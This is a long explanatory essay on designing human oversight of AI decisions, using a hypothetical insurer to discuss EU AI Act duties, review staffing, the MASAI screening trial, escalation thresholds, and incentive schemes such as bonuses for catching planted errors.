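The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Employers must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using such a system at work, which gives representatives a good opportunity to ask for an audit.

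Deployers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. This may be too short for an insurer, because a customer may not sue over a wrongful refusal until a year or two later.

Of the five conditions, the two articles clearly cover expertise and authority, and they partly cover evidence by requiring output that can be interpreted. Neither sets a minimum review time or catch rate, and neither protects a reviewer who overrides the AI from losing a bonus or a job. "Support" could be read to include enough time, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A company could probably produce a convincing compliance file without ever planting an error to test whether reviewers catch it.

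These duties don't apply yet, although Chaturvedi and colleagues treat them as already in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date some guides still give, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before then. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) don't change the wording of either article, although the Commission may limit Article 14 for products that other EU laws regulate at least as strictly.

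Older systems are largely exempt. If a company starts using a hiring system before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to introduce a system early and then avoid major changes to it, including changes that would make it easier to oversee.

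## Choosing how much people review, and giving them power to stop the system

An audit can show that reviewers are rushed or powerless, but the insurer still has to decide how many claims they should review. The break-even calculation showed that more review isn't always better, and companies that review less report larger gains. Pereira and colleagues found a median productivity gain of 71% under the escalation model and 30% under the approval model. An executive who wants to abolish approvals could use these figures to argue for it.

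But as Pereira and colleagues caution, the numbers don't show that less oversight makes a company more productive, because companies used the two models for different work. They typically chose escalation for high-volume tasks with recoverable mistakes, such as complaints about a missing food delivery, and approval or collaboration for regulated or high-stakes work. The results by function also don't simply follow the amount of oversight.

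| Function | Usual model | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| IT operations | Escalation | 90% |
| Field service | Approval | 80% |
| Customer support | Escalation | 71% |
| Clinical documentation | Approval | 66% |
| Coding | Collaboration | 54% |
| Claims processing | Escalation | 50% |

Field service and clinical documentation gained more when a person approved every output than claims processing did under escalation. Oversight probably still accounts for part of the 71–30 gap, since approving outputs takes time, but a comparison of different companies doing different tasks can't show how much.

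Productivity figures also leave out some harms. One technology company in the study reported that AI kept 82% of support tickets away from its staff, with a resolution rate of 71%. The study's appendix lists these measures separately because a ticket can count as kept away from staff when the customer gave up on the chatbot. At an insurer, a wrongly refused claim that nobody appeals would look like one settled quickly and cheaply.

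### Matching the model to the decision

The insurer can use different models across the company, and even within one type of claim, depending on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, what the law requires and how many cases there are.

| Decision | Model | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $150 for a lost suitcase | Escalation | Mistakes are cheap and there are thousands of claims |
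| Refuse a claim for water damage | Approval | The customer bears the cost of a mistake and may not appeal |
| Settle a house fire | Collaboration | Claims are rare and expensive, and the file lacks important facts |
| Issue a medical report that a doctor must sign | Approval | The law requires it |

A decision is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. The insurer can later approve a claim it wrongly refused, but that doesn't undo the three months a family has spent in a damp house. It can also recover overpayments, but few customers report them.

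A legal duty sets a minimum level of human review, however capable the AI is. Doctors in the Stanford study had to approve every AI-written note because the notes are legal documents. If the law requires a signature on work that rarely needs correcting, the company can't skip the check, but it can make the check quicker, for example by showing the recording next to each sentence.

Treating payments and refusals differently is sensible but not enough. Cigna's system did this, and its doctors still reportedly spent only 1.2 seconds on each denial. Another weakness of combining several models is that nobody knows which path a case should take, as Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) warn in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The insurer needs a written rule for claims that the AI would pay in part, because the unpaid part is a refusal.

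Approving every output can also wear reviewers down. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were small and the task was artificial, but the participants' preference supports escalation.

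### Staffing the review

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and escalates 12% of them, and adjusters spend six minutes on each escalated claim. Reviewing those 1,200 claims takes 120 hours. If an adjuster can review for seven hours a day, the insurer needs about 18 people. Having adjusters approve all 10,000 claims at the same pace would take 1,000 hours and 143 people, so volume alone can make it impractical for people to approve every claim.

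Eighteen adjusters provide 126 hours, only six more than the work requires, so one absence is enough to start a backlog. If a storm doubles the number of claims and the insurer adds no staff, each escalated claim gets about three minutes instead of six, though the records will still show that a person reviewed every one.

When a storm brings in more claims than reviewers can handle, the insurer can add reviewers, let customers wait, escalate fewer claims or slow the AI's decisions. Escalating fewer claims is the most tempting because the insurer only has to change a setting to clear the backlog. This may be right if the insurer has evidence that the AI can safely decide the claims people would no longer review, but a rise in the number of claims isn't evidence of that.

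Someone therefore needs the authority to slow the rate at which the AI settles claims or sends them for review. This should be the person who answers for the quality of review, and their bonus shouldn't depend on how many claims the department closes. They can't stop customers from filing claims, but they can let small payments continue, hold refusals until an adjuster is free and tell customers about the delay. The insurer could decide in advance when to slow the AI, for example when adjusters have less than five minutes per claim. An unreviewed claim should stay in the queue, because a system that lets claims through after a deadline will skip review when adjusters are busiest.

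### The MASAI trial

The best way to find out whether people can safely review less is to compare full and reduced review on the same kind of case. Researchers in Sweden did this for breast cancer screening in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, which is called double reading. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either double reading or AI-supported reading.

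In the procedure described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. A radiologist made the final decision on whether to call the woman back, so the AI mainly determined how much human attention each case received.

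The number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Screening also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, with almost no change in false alarms. The researchers counted readings but didn't measure the time saved. In the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduction would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour.

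The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported final figures of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a ratio of at most 1.2, or 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the new procedure narrowly passed.

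Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 with AI support compared with 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence for higher sensitivity, which is the share of all cancers that screening catches. Gommers and colleagues report 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Most of this increase comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and some of those might never have made the women ill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

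MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were mostly experienced and worked at a single centre. But results were similar in Denmark's national programme, where readers' workload fell by a third and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show that the remaining radiologist was necessary. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as standard reading (a ratio of 0.98). A hospital that wanted to remove the last radiologist could cite that result, although it would still have to decide who is responsible for a missed cancer.

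Total workload can fall while the number of difficult cases rises. In MASAI, the share of mammograms that radiologists discussed at a consensus meeting stayed at about 4%. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated a different design, in which AI replaces one of the two readers and a person settles disagreements. Human workload fell by 30–45%, but the share of cases that a person had to settle rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. An insurer that plans its staffing from total workload alone could end up with too few senior adjusters.

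An insurer could run a similar trial by randomly assigning claims to the old and new review procedures for three months, then tracking appeals and complaints for a year. The Swedish researchers started in 2021 and didn't have their main result until 2026, after many regions had begun to adopt the method. Those regions had some evidence from the earlier safety analysis.

### Which cases go to a person

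Many systems send a case to a person when the model's confidence is below a threshold. This works only if the scores are calibrated, as in the fact-checking experiment. In MASAI's interim analysis, the 7% of mammograms with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers found at screening, so it made sense to give those mammograms a second reader.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how arbitrary an untested threshold can be. The study had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. All eight versions were 68% to 70% accurate. But a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have sent 0.9% of the answers in one version and 41.0% in another. An insurer with 10,000 claims a day and six minutes per review would need two adjusters at the lower rate and 59 at the higher one.

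The scores varied so much partly because of how the software extracted them. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, the software could record a probability from a point before the final answer. A small change to the instructions can therefore unintentionally change who gets reviewed, so the insurer should recheck its threshold after every such change.

Another common method is to run the AI several times and send a person only the cases where the answers differ. In Yorke's study, the human coders disagreed with about a fifth of the answers that all eight versions agreed on (191 questions). The coders may have been wrong on some of these. But versions of one model can all make the same mistake, and this method would never send those cases to a person.

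The insurer can add fixed rules that don't depend on the AI's score. It could escalate every refusal, every claim above $20,000 and every claim involving a product covered for less than a year. The last rule would catch the claims for new home batteries that the AI misjudges with high confidence.

### Whether reviewers see the AI's answer first

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may stop thinking for themselves, so Darapaneni and colleagues recommend making them record their own judgement before they see it. The evidence is more mixed than this advice suggests.

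*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at a company that generates video advertisements. People reviewed the same 60 advertisements with and without an AI's list of possible faults. They marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes with the list and 26% without it. For one reviewer who worked both ways, the share of scenes marked fell from 25% in the first third of the session without the list to 12% in the last third, but stayed much steadier with the list.

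Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the additional marks were correct. The AI may have helped people notice real faults, or led them to report faults that weren't there. In a separate test, fewer than half of the AI's product warnings were correct.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that showing people a recommendation can change how much evidence they require before they say yes, even when overall performance stays the same. An insurer that measures only accuracy could miss this. If adjusters become more willing to refuse claims, they may refuse more valid ones but also catch more fraud. The two effects may cancel out in the average, even though they affect different customers.

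MASAI's radiologists saw the risk score from the start but read each mammogram once before the AI's marks appeared. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, because someone who knows a case is high-risk will probably look harder. False alarms didn't increase, though Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI.

For expensive refusals, the insurer could have the adjuster enter a provisional decision, then show the AI's answer and let the adjuster revise it. This takes longer, but it records how often the AI changes adjusters' minds and whether the changes are improvements. For routine claims, the insurer can choose between the two versions of the screen by planting the same known errors in both and comparing how many errors adjusters catch and how many good decisions they change to bad ones.

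Reviewers' accuracy may also depend on what they are asked to do. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked an AI's work on tables of emissions data were slightly more accurate if they had to correct its errors (68%) than if they didn't (66%). People who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors uncorrected, so a review team made up only of enthusiasts would be a poor choice.

### Checking the cases that nobody flagged

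Any escalation rule misses some mistakes, and reviewers who see only the flagged cases don't learn about those mistakes. In the advertising study, reviewers found a problem with the script in 88 reviews. If the company had asked about the script only where the AI had flagged something, it would have skipped the question in 60 of them. Agarwaal and colleagues kept every question in every review, which is feasible for 15-second advertisements but not for 10,000 claims a day.

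Reviewing a random sample takes less staff time. The insurer in the staffing example settles 8,800 claims a day without review. If adjusters decided 120 of these from scratch each day, at 12 minutes each, the work would take 24 hours a day, or four more people, and the insurer would have 600 checked claims in a five-day week.

The sample will miss most mistakes. If the AI is wrong on 0.5% of the unflagged claims, it makes 44 mistakes a day, and the adjusters will find about three a week. They review the sample to learn whether the error rate is rising and which kind of claim to add to the escalation rule next. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend checking a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, because agreements, unlike overrides, tend to go unnoticed.

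### A stop rule with a named owner

Finding more mistakes achieves little if nobody can act on them. A stop rule sets in advance what result triggers a pause, which decisions the pause covers, who orders it and what has to happen before the system restarts.

The insurer could pause automatic refusals if the weekly sample of 600 contains eight or more mistakes. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, this would happen by chance less than once a year. If the error rate rose to 2%, the sample would reach the limit in about nine weeks out of ten. A limit of four would detect an increase sooner, but it would also pause refusals in about a third of ordinary weeks, and managers would soon ignore it.

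MASAI had a rule of this kind. Standard screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could halt the trial if the rate with AI support fell to 3. They calculated that they needed 80,000 women to check this reliably. Reaching that number took more than a year, so they also monitored how often radiologists called women back. A sudden drop could have meant that the radiologists were missing cancers. An insurer whose appeals take months to arrive also needs an early signal, such as the number of planted errors that adjusters catch.

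The rule should have a named owner, with a deputy for nights and holidays, who can act without the head of claims' approval. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a body that can stop a deployment and whose reporting line survives a reorganisation. Adjusters should have a smaller version of this power, as NUMMI's workers did when they could stop the line. An adjuster who sees three strange refusals of battery claims in a morning could pause that type of claim for a few hours while the owner investigates.

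Stopping the system also makes customers with valid claims wait longer for their money, and the insurer has to plan who will do the extra work. If it paused all automatic decisions, people would have to decide 8,800 more claims a day, which would take 880 hours even at six minutes each. Its 18 adjusters couldn't do that, and the owner would be under great pressure never to use the rule. Pausing only the refusals is more realistic. If refusals make up 5% of the automatic decisions, pausing them would add 440 claims and 44 hours of work a day, which seven extra adjusters could handle.

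## Paying and measuring the people who oversee AI

Reviewers who can stop an AI system still need a reason to look for its mistakes. If the insurer's AI is wrong on 1% of claims, an adjuster who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time. An adjuster who reads carefully gets tired and rarely finds a mistake, and a manager can't easily see who is reading carefully.

### Why better AI makes careful review more expensive

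The fewer mistakes an AI makes, the more it costs to reward people for catching them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company may then rationally give up human-AI collaboration even where it would produce the best results. The company may delay adopting better AI, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

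A simple model by Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, shows how quickly the cost rises. The AI is wrong on a share p of claims. An adjuster chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and catches that share of the AI's errors. The effort costs the adjuster the equivalent of e²/2 dollars, so each bit of extra care is harder than the last. The insurer pays a reward R for every claim that ends with the correct decision. The adjuster's expected gain per claim is:

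R × (1 − p + pe) − e²/2

At effort level e, a small increase in effort raises the expected reward by Rp per unit and the cost by e per unit, so the adjuster stops at e = Rp. If the insurer wants half the errors caught, it has to pay R = 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct claim | Expected pay per claim | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $9,950 |
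| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $999,500 |

The effort costs the adjuster only about 12 cents a claim in each case. Nearly all the pay is for decisions that the AI got right without help. At an error rate of 1%, an adjuster who approved everything would still collect $49.50 a claim. The insurer can't recover this money by charging adjusters a fee, because the model rules out negative pay. Under these assumptions, review at a 1% error rate is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about $10,000.

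The adjuster's effort depends on what they believe p is. If they think the AI is wrong on 0.5% of claims when the true figure is 1%, the $50 reward produces an effort of 0.25 instead of 0.5. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a related model that workers who overrate an AI can cut their effort so much that a better AI lowers combined performance. Telling adjusters the AI's measured error rate is a cheap way to reduce this problem.

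Choosing a less reliable AI is harder to justify, although the idea has some support. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, had already modelled a company that invests less in an AI's reliability so that its staff keep making an effort. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those whose AI was only 75% accurate stayed more alert and improved their own skills. But in Yin and colleagues' model, if an AI has a 10% error rate and an adjuster catches half its errors, 5% still get through, compared with 1% for an AI with a 1% error rate and no adjuster.

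It makes more sense to concentrate review where the AI is likely to fail, as Wharton also recommends. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong on 2% of all claims but on 8% of the riskiest fifth. Getting reviewers to catch half the errors takes a reward of $25 a claim at a 2% error rate and $6.25 at 8%. An escalation rule that finds the risky claims therefore also lowers the reward needed to motivate their reviewers.

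Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond a fixed reward per claim to every rule that bases pay only on how many final decisions are correct, including random spot checks, accuracy thresholds and comparisons with colleagues. To keep effort above some minimum at every error rate p, expected pay under such a rule has to grow without limit as p approaches zero. With a fixed reward, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p, so it is a hundred times higher at an error rate of 0.1% than at 10%. For more complicated rules, the proof guarantees only growth in line with the logarithm of 1/p, a threefold increase over the same range.

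The proof also requires one rule to work at every error rate, and a company that knows its AI's error rate can do better. At a 1% error rate, the insurer could pay $82 for each batch of 100 claims that contains no mistakes. The adjuster would again catch half the errors, for about 50 cents a claim instead of almost $50. But the insurer would have to check all 100 claims to confirm that a batch had no mistakes, and change the batch size whenever the AI improved.

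### Bonuses for planted errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose paying for catching seeded errors, which companies can also use to measure oversight. Suppose the insurer plants an error in 5% of claims and pays $10 for each one caught. The adjuster can't tell which claims these are, so has to put the same effort into every claim. The expected gain per claim is 0.05 × $10 × e − e²/2, which is highest at e = 0.5. This doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, so the adjuster also catches half the real errors, however rare they are. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents a claim.

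In a shift of 400 claims, the adjuster would see 20 planted errors, catch ten and earn $100. Planting an error in one claim in 200 and paying $100 for each one caught would give the same incentive at the same expected cost. The insurer would need fewer planted errors, but the adjuster's pay would depend more on luck, because a shift would contain only two.

The scheme fails if adjusters can recognise the planted errors. If they think an ordinary claim has a 4% chance of being planted, instead of 5%, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can always tell, they have no reason to check real claims, but their results on the planted ones may look excellent. Yin and colleagues also favour planting the AI's own past mistakes, because they look like any other output. Altering correct outputs is easier but can leave traces. Such traces matter less in work such as proofreading, where a reviewer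 has to read the whole text to find even a clumsy error.

Real errors may also differ from the planted ones. In laboratory searches for rare objects, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that inserting known targets and giving feedback reduced misses, but helped little with targets that looked different from the inserted ones. If the insurer plants only wrong sums, its adjusters may become good at finding those and still overlook a misread policy clause. The insurer should add new kinds of mistakes as it discovers them.

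Some adjusters will resent being tested, even if the insurer tells them about the tests. The insurer has to disclose more to use the bonus than to measure performance, because adjusters can respond to the bonus only if they know its size and roughly how many errors the insurer plants. The insurer can also reveal each planted error right after the adjuster's decision, and promise that missing one carries no penalty beyond losing the bonus.

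Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers who behave largely as the model assumes. This shows that the mathematics works, but not that real adjusters would respond the same way.

### False threat images at airports

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats. Few passengers carry bombs, so software projects recorded X-ray images of weapons and explosives onto images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. Screeners learn whether they caught each one. At many airports, under EU rules, those who catch too few must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. Because screeners face consequences for poor results rather than earning a bonus for each catch, the airports' experience doesn't show whether Yin and colleagues' payment scheme works.

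Planting errors addresses a well-documented weakness, which is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies tried in another study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Rewards can help too, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that a target's frequency had a stronger effect than the reward for finding it. Planted errors may therefore work partly by making errors more common, a benefit the payment model leaves out.

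Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate the realism of 600 images with projected threats from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse. Most of the unrealistic images showed threats projected onto loose items in a tray, where 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected into bags.

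Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the rate for real threats to be lower, because unrealistic images are easier to spot. But screeners who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test. An insurer could similarly use planted errors to identify adjusters who need help before it relied on the catch rate itself.

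The gap between test results and real performance may be large. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% come from different screeners and different kinds of test, so they can't be compared directly. But they are a good reason to check the results from planted errors against another test, such as sending undercover staff through the checkpoint. An insurer could have a few employees file false claims that go through the whole process.

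In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collected results for years but made little use of them. *Aviation Security*, a report by the government's audit office, GAO, found that airports had submitted incomplete data in every year from 2009 to 2014 and that the TSA had never analysed the results nationally. The TSA did so in 2017 and concluded that projected threats were good for keeping screeners vigilant but of little use for designing training. Undercover tests that year still found deficiencies in screeners' performance, according to GAO's later *Aviation Security* report.

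Planted cases don't always work better than simpler methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each image.

### An experiment with bonuses for independent work

A reviewer may accept the AI's answer even when they know their own is more likely to be right. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a formula. Let G be how much more a right decision is worth to the reviewer than a wrong one, and c the cost to them of working out the answer alone. The reviewer accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than c/G. If a right decision is worth $10 more to them than a wrong one, and working out the answer takes effort they value at $1, they will accept the AI's answer even when they are up to 10 percentage points more accurate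 than the AI.

Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy on 180 people recruited online. Each had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. One group got a flat reward for correct answers. A second got half that reward, plus a bonus for every correct answer they worked out themselves. A third got a larger bonus, but only when the AI's confidence was low. All three groups could earn at most £1.80.

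| | Flat reward | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

When every image carried a bonus, many participants pretended to work independently by clicking "solve" and entering the answer the AI had just shown them. Some may have agreed with the AI, but several admitted doing this for the money. Limiting the bonus to uncertain cases reduced the pretence but did not end it.

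The experiment is good evidence that bonuses change how people use AI, but much weaker evidence that they improve the results. Holstein and colleagues report the targeted bonus's one-point gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but a standardised difference of 0.09 between two groups of 60 people would normally be well within what chance could produce. The targeted group also found the work more demanding and finished fewer images, so it gave about 15 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16 under the flat reward.

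### When an employer settles for careless work

If motivating careful work becomes too expensive, an employer can redesign the job so that it no longer requires care. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) argues that AI encourages this because it makes passable work much easier and excellent work only slightly easier.

Suppose a careful adjuster always produces work worth $100 an hour. A careless one does so 80% of the time, and otherwise produces nothing of value. Care costs the adjuster $10 of effort an hour, and careless work costs $6. The insurer can't observe effort, so it pays a wage w only for good results. Careful work is at least as attractive to the adjuster if:

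w − 10 ≥ 0.8w − 6

The wage therefore has to be at least $20, which leaves the insurer $80. If the insurer accepted careless work, it could pay an average of $6, assuming the adjuster has no better offer elsewhere, but it would keep only $74, so it prefers the careful adjuster.

Now AI reduces the effort to $9 for careful work and $3 for careless work. Careful work has become easier, but the insurer must pay $30 to secure it because carelessness has become much more tempting. That leaves the insurer $70. Careless work requires a wage of only $3 and leaves $77, so the insurer switches to it. Its profit has fallen from $80 to $77, and the adjuster, who used to earn $10 an hour more than the effort was worth, now gains nothing. The insurer may be unable to prevent this by rejecting the AI, because adjusters who can use it without permission will do so.

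The result is theoretical. It depends on how hard carelessness is to detect and on AI widening the gap between careful and careless work, which Fahn and colleagues infer from studies of tasks such as writing and customer support. If the insurer tied the wage to a test with planted errors, and careless adjusters passed it only half the time, a wage of $12 would be enough to make careful work worthwhile. The insurer would then keep $88, less the cost of the test.

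### Measures that reward approval or objection

Many employers already measure reviewers in ways that discourage them from objecting. An insurance adjuster judged by claims closed per hour loses time with every override. One judged by how often they agree with the AI loses points for overriding it, even when it is wrong. Rewarding the number of overrides would be no better, because it would encourage reviewers to object when the AI is right.

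| Measure | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| Claims closed per hour | Approving without reading |
| Share of AI decisions accepted | Letting mistakes pass |
| Number of overrides | Changing correct decisions |
| Overrides that a second adjuster confirms | Stopping mistakes that are easy to prove |
| Planted errors caught, less correct decisions spoiled | Reading every claim, if the planted errors are realistic |

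Paying for confirmed overrides avoids the contracting paradox in Yin and colleagues' model, because the insurer pays nothing for decisions the AI got right. At an error rate of 1%, a bonus of $50 for each real mistake caught would produce an effort of 0.5. The adjuster would earn the bonus on one claim in 200, so it would cost the insurer an average of 25 cents a claim, the same as the scheme with planted errors. But if a new version of the AI reduced the error rate to 0.1% and the bonus stayed at $50, effort would fall to 0.05, whereas planted errors would keep it at 0.5.

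A bonus for confirmed overrides can also encourage too many weak ones. If writing up an override takes $2 worth of effort, an adjuster gains by challenging any decision with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. The insurer could count unreasonable overrides against the adjuster, but not reasonable ones that turn out to be mistaken. The second adjuster should judge each override by what was in the file at the time. An adjuster who questions an odd invoice has done the job properly even if the plumber later proves it was genuine.

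Companies could also reward checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can pass tasks to an AI. In the model, rewarding observable checking reduces harmful delegation, though it helps some workers more than others. In practice, workers paid a bonus for opening photographs would open many without studying most of them.

The insurer should expect to revise whatever it chooses. Gong and colleagues draw this lesson from the medical-device company that halved its quota for AI use. They argue that a company can't predict how staff will respond to a target, so it should look at the work behind the numbers early and adjust. The insurer could try a new bonus in a few teams for three months and read a sample of their overrides before extending it.

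### How far professional norms can replace bonuses

In all these models, people take care only if they are paid to. Many adjusters, doctors and engineers would check carefully anyway, because they take pride in their work or don't want to harm anyone. Wharton's summary advises that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, but it cites no measurements of them. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment didn't capture professional commitment. People who classify photographs for a few pence each probably have less of it than an adjuster who has spoken to a family whose kitchen flooded.

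Adding norms to Yin and colleagues' formula suggests that the kind of norm matters. Suppose an adjuster gets no bonus but values preventing a wrongful refusal as much as earning $50. Effort is then 50 × p, which is 0.5 at an error rate of 1% and 0.05 at 0.1%. Concern for customers, like a financial reward, therefore motivates less effort as the AI makes fewer errors. But a sense of duty to read every file properly can survive however good the AI becomes, because it doesn't depend on finding errors.

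Laboratory research gives norms some support. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people motivated by the task itself missed fewer rare targets. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when these are rare. Some of the drop in detection therefore probably comes from how attention works, so pride in the work and pay won't fully remove it.

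A bad measure can also weaken a company's existing norms. At the medical-device company, some employees had used the AI assistant before anyone required it. When the quota fell, even they submitted fewer repeated and off-task queries, which suggests the higher quota had led willing users to pad their numbers. An adjuster who reads files thoroughly out of conviction may stop if it means missing an hourly target.

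For experienced, salaried adjusters, the insurer could start by removing speed targets, planting errors and telling each adjuster privately which ones they caught and missed. If the catch rate holds up as the AI improves, the insurer doesn't need to pay a bonus. If the rate falls even though adjusters have enough time and can see the evidence, the insurer has good reason to try paying them for catching planted errors.

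## Job security, workers' say and the skills that oversight needs

A bonus for catching errors means little to an adjuster who expects to lose their job within a year. Helping may even hurt the adjuster, because every mistake that staff explain to the developers makes the AI better able to replace them. At the logistics company that automated its invoices, experts explained thousands of AI mistakes, and the company then needed two people for the task instead of seven.

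Suppose an insurance adjuster would lose $40,000 in income if dismissed, and showing the AI how to spot an inflated plumber's bill raises the chance of dismissal from 10% to 25%. Sharing that knowledge then costs the adjuster $6,000 on average, so a $1,000 bonus for joining the project won't cover the loss. Keeping quiet is also safe, because the insurer never knew about the rule and won't notice that it's missing.

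Fear can distort the insurer's records too. Adjusters who think the insurer is deciding whom to keep have a reason to hide their mistakes. Some may override the AI's correct decisions to make it look worse, and others may avoid using it altogether. The insurer would then misjudge the AI's error rate and the value of its reviewers.

Yalcinkaya and Bidwell rank job insecurity as the second most important personal barrier to using AI, after lack of trust in it. They recommend training before and after deployment, routes into other jobs, and rewards that let staff share the benefits. They base these recommendations mainly on one qualitative study and an earlier literature review, so it is unclear how well the remedies work. Their review also concentrates on whether people accept and use AI, so the claim that workers withhold knowledge or hide errors is based more on workers' incentives than on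 measurements.

Workers have some reason to worry about their jobs. In an ifo Institute survey, about half of companies in Germany said job cuts because of AI were possible, according to Euro Security's summary, *AI is transforming workforce planning* (2026).

### Early savings and later gains

De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer (2026), in *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, argue that workers' reactions will eventually decide which AI strategy is more profitable. They expect automation to produce gains early, and augmentation to cost more at first but do better in the long run. They support this with a survey and a prediction, and the survey is much stronger evidence than the prediction.

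In a January 2026 survey of 1,294 full-time desk workers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, about 62% thought their employer's main aim in adopting AI was to augment employees' abilities, and 34% thought it was to automate work and cut costs. Among senior leaders, 81% thought the main aim was augmentation, compared with 53% of employees who manage nobody. Many were probably guessing, because only 44% said their organisation had formally announced any AI plans.

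Employees who perceived augmentation reported a 32% lower intention to leave than those who perceived automation. Those who felt forced to use AI reported producing "workslop", or careless AI-generated work, at a 65% higher rate than those who felt encouraged. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already dislike their employer may suspect it of planning to automate their jobs, and a company in financial trouble may both cut jobs and be an unpleasant place to work.

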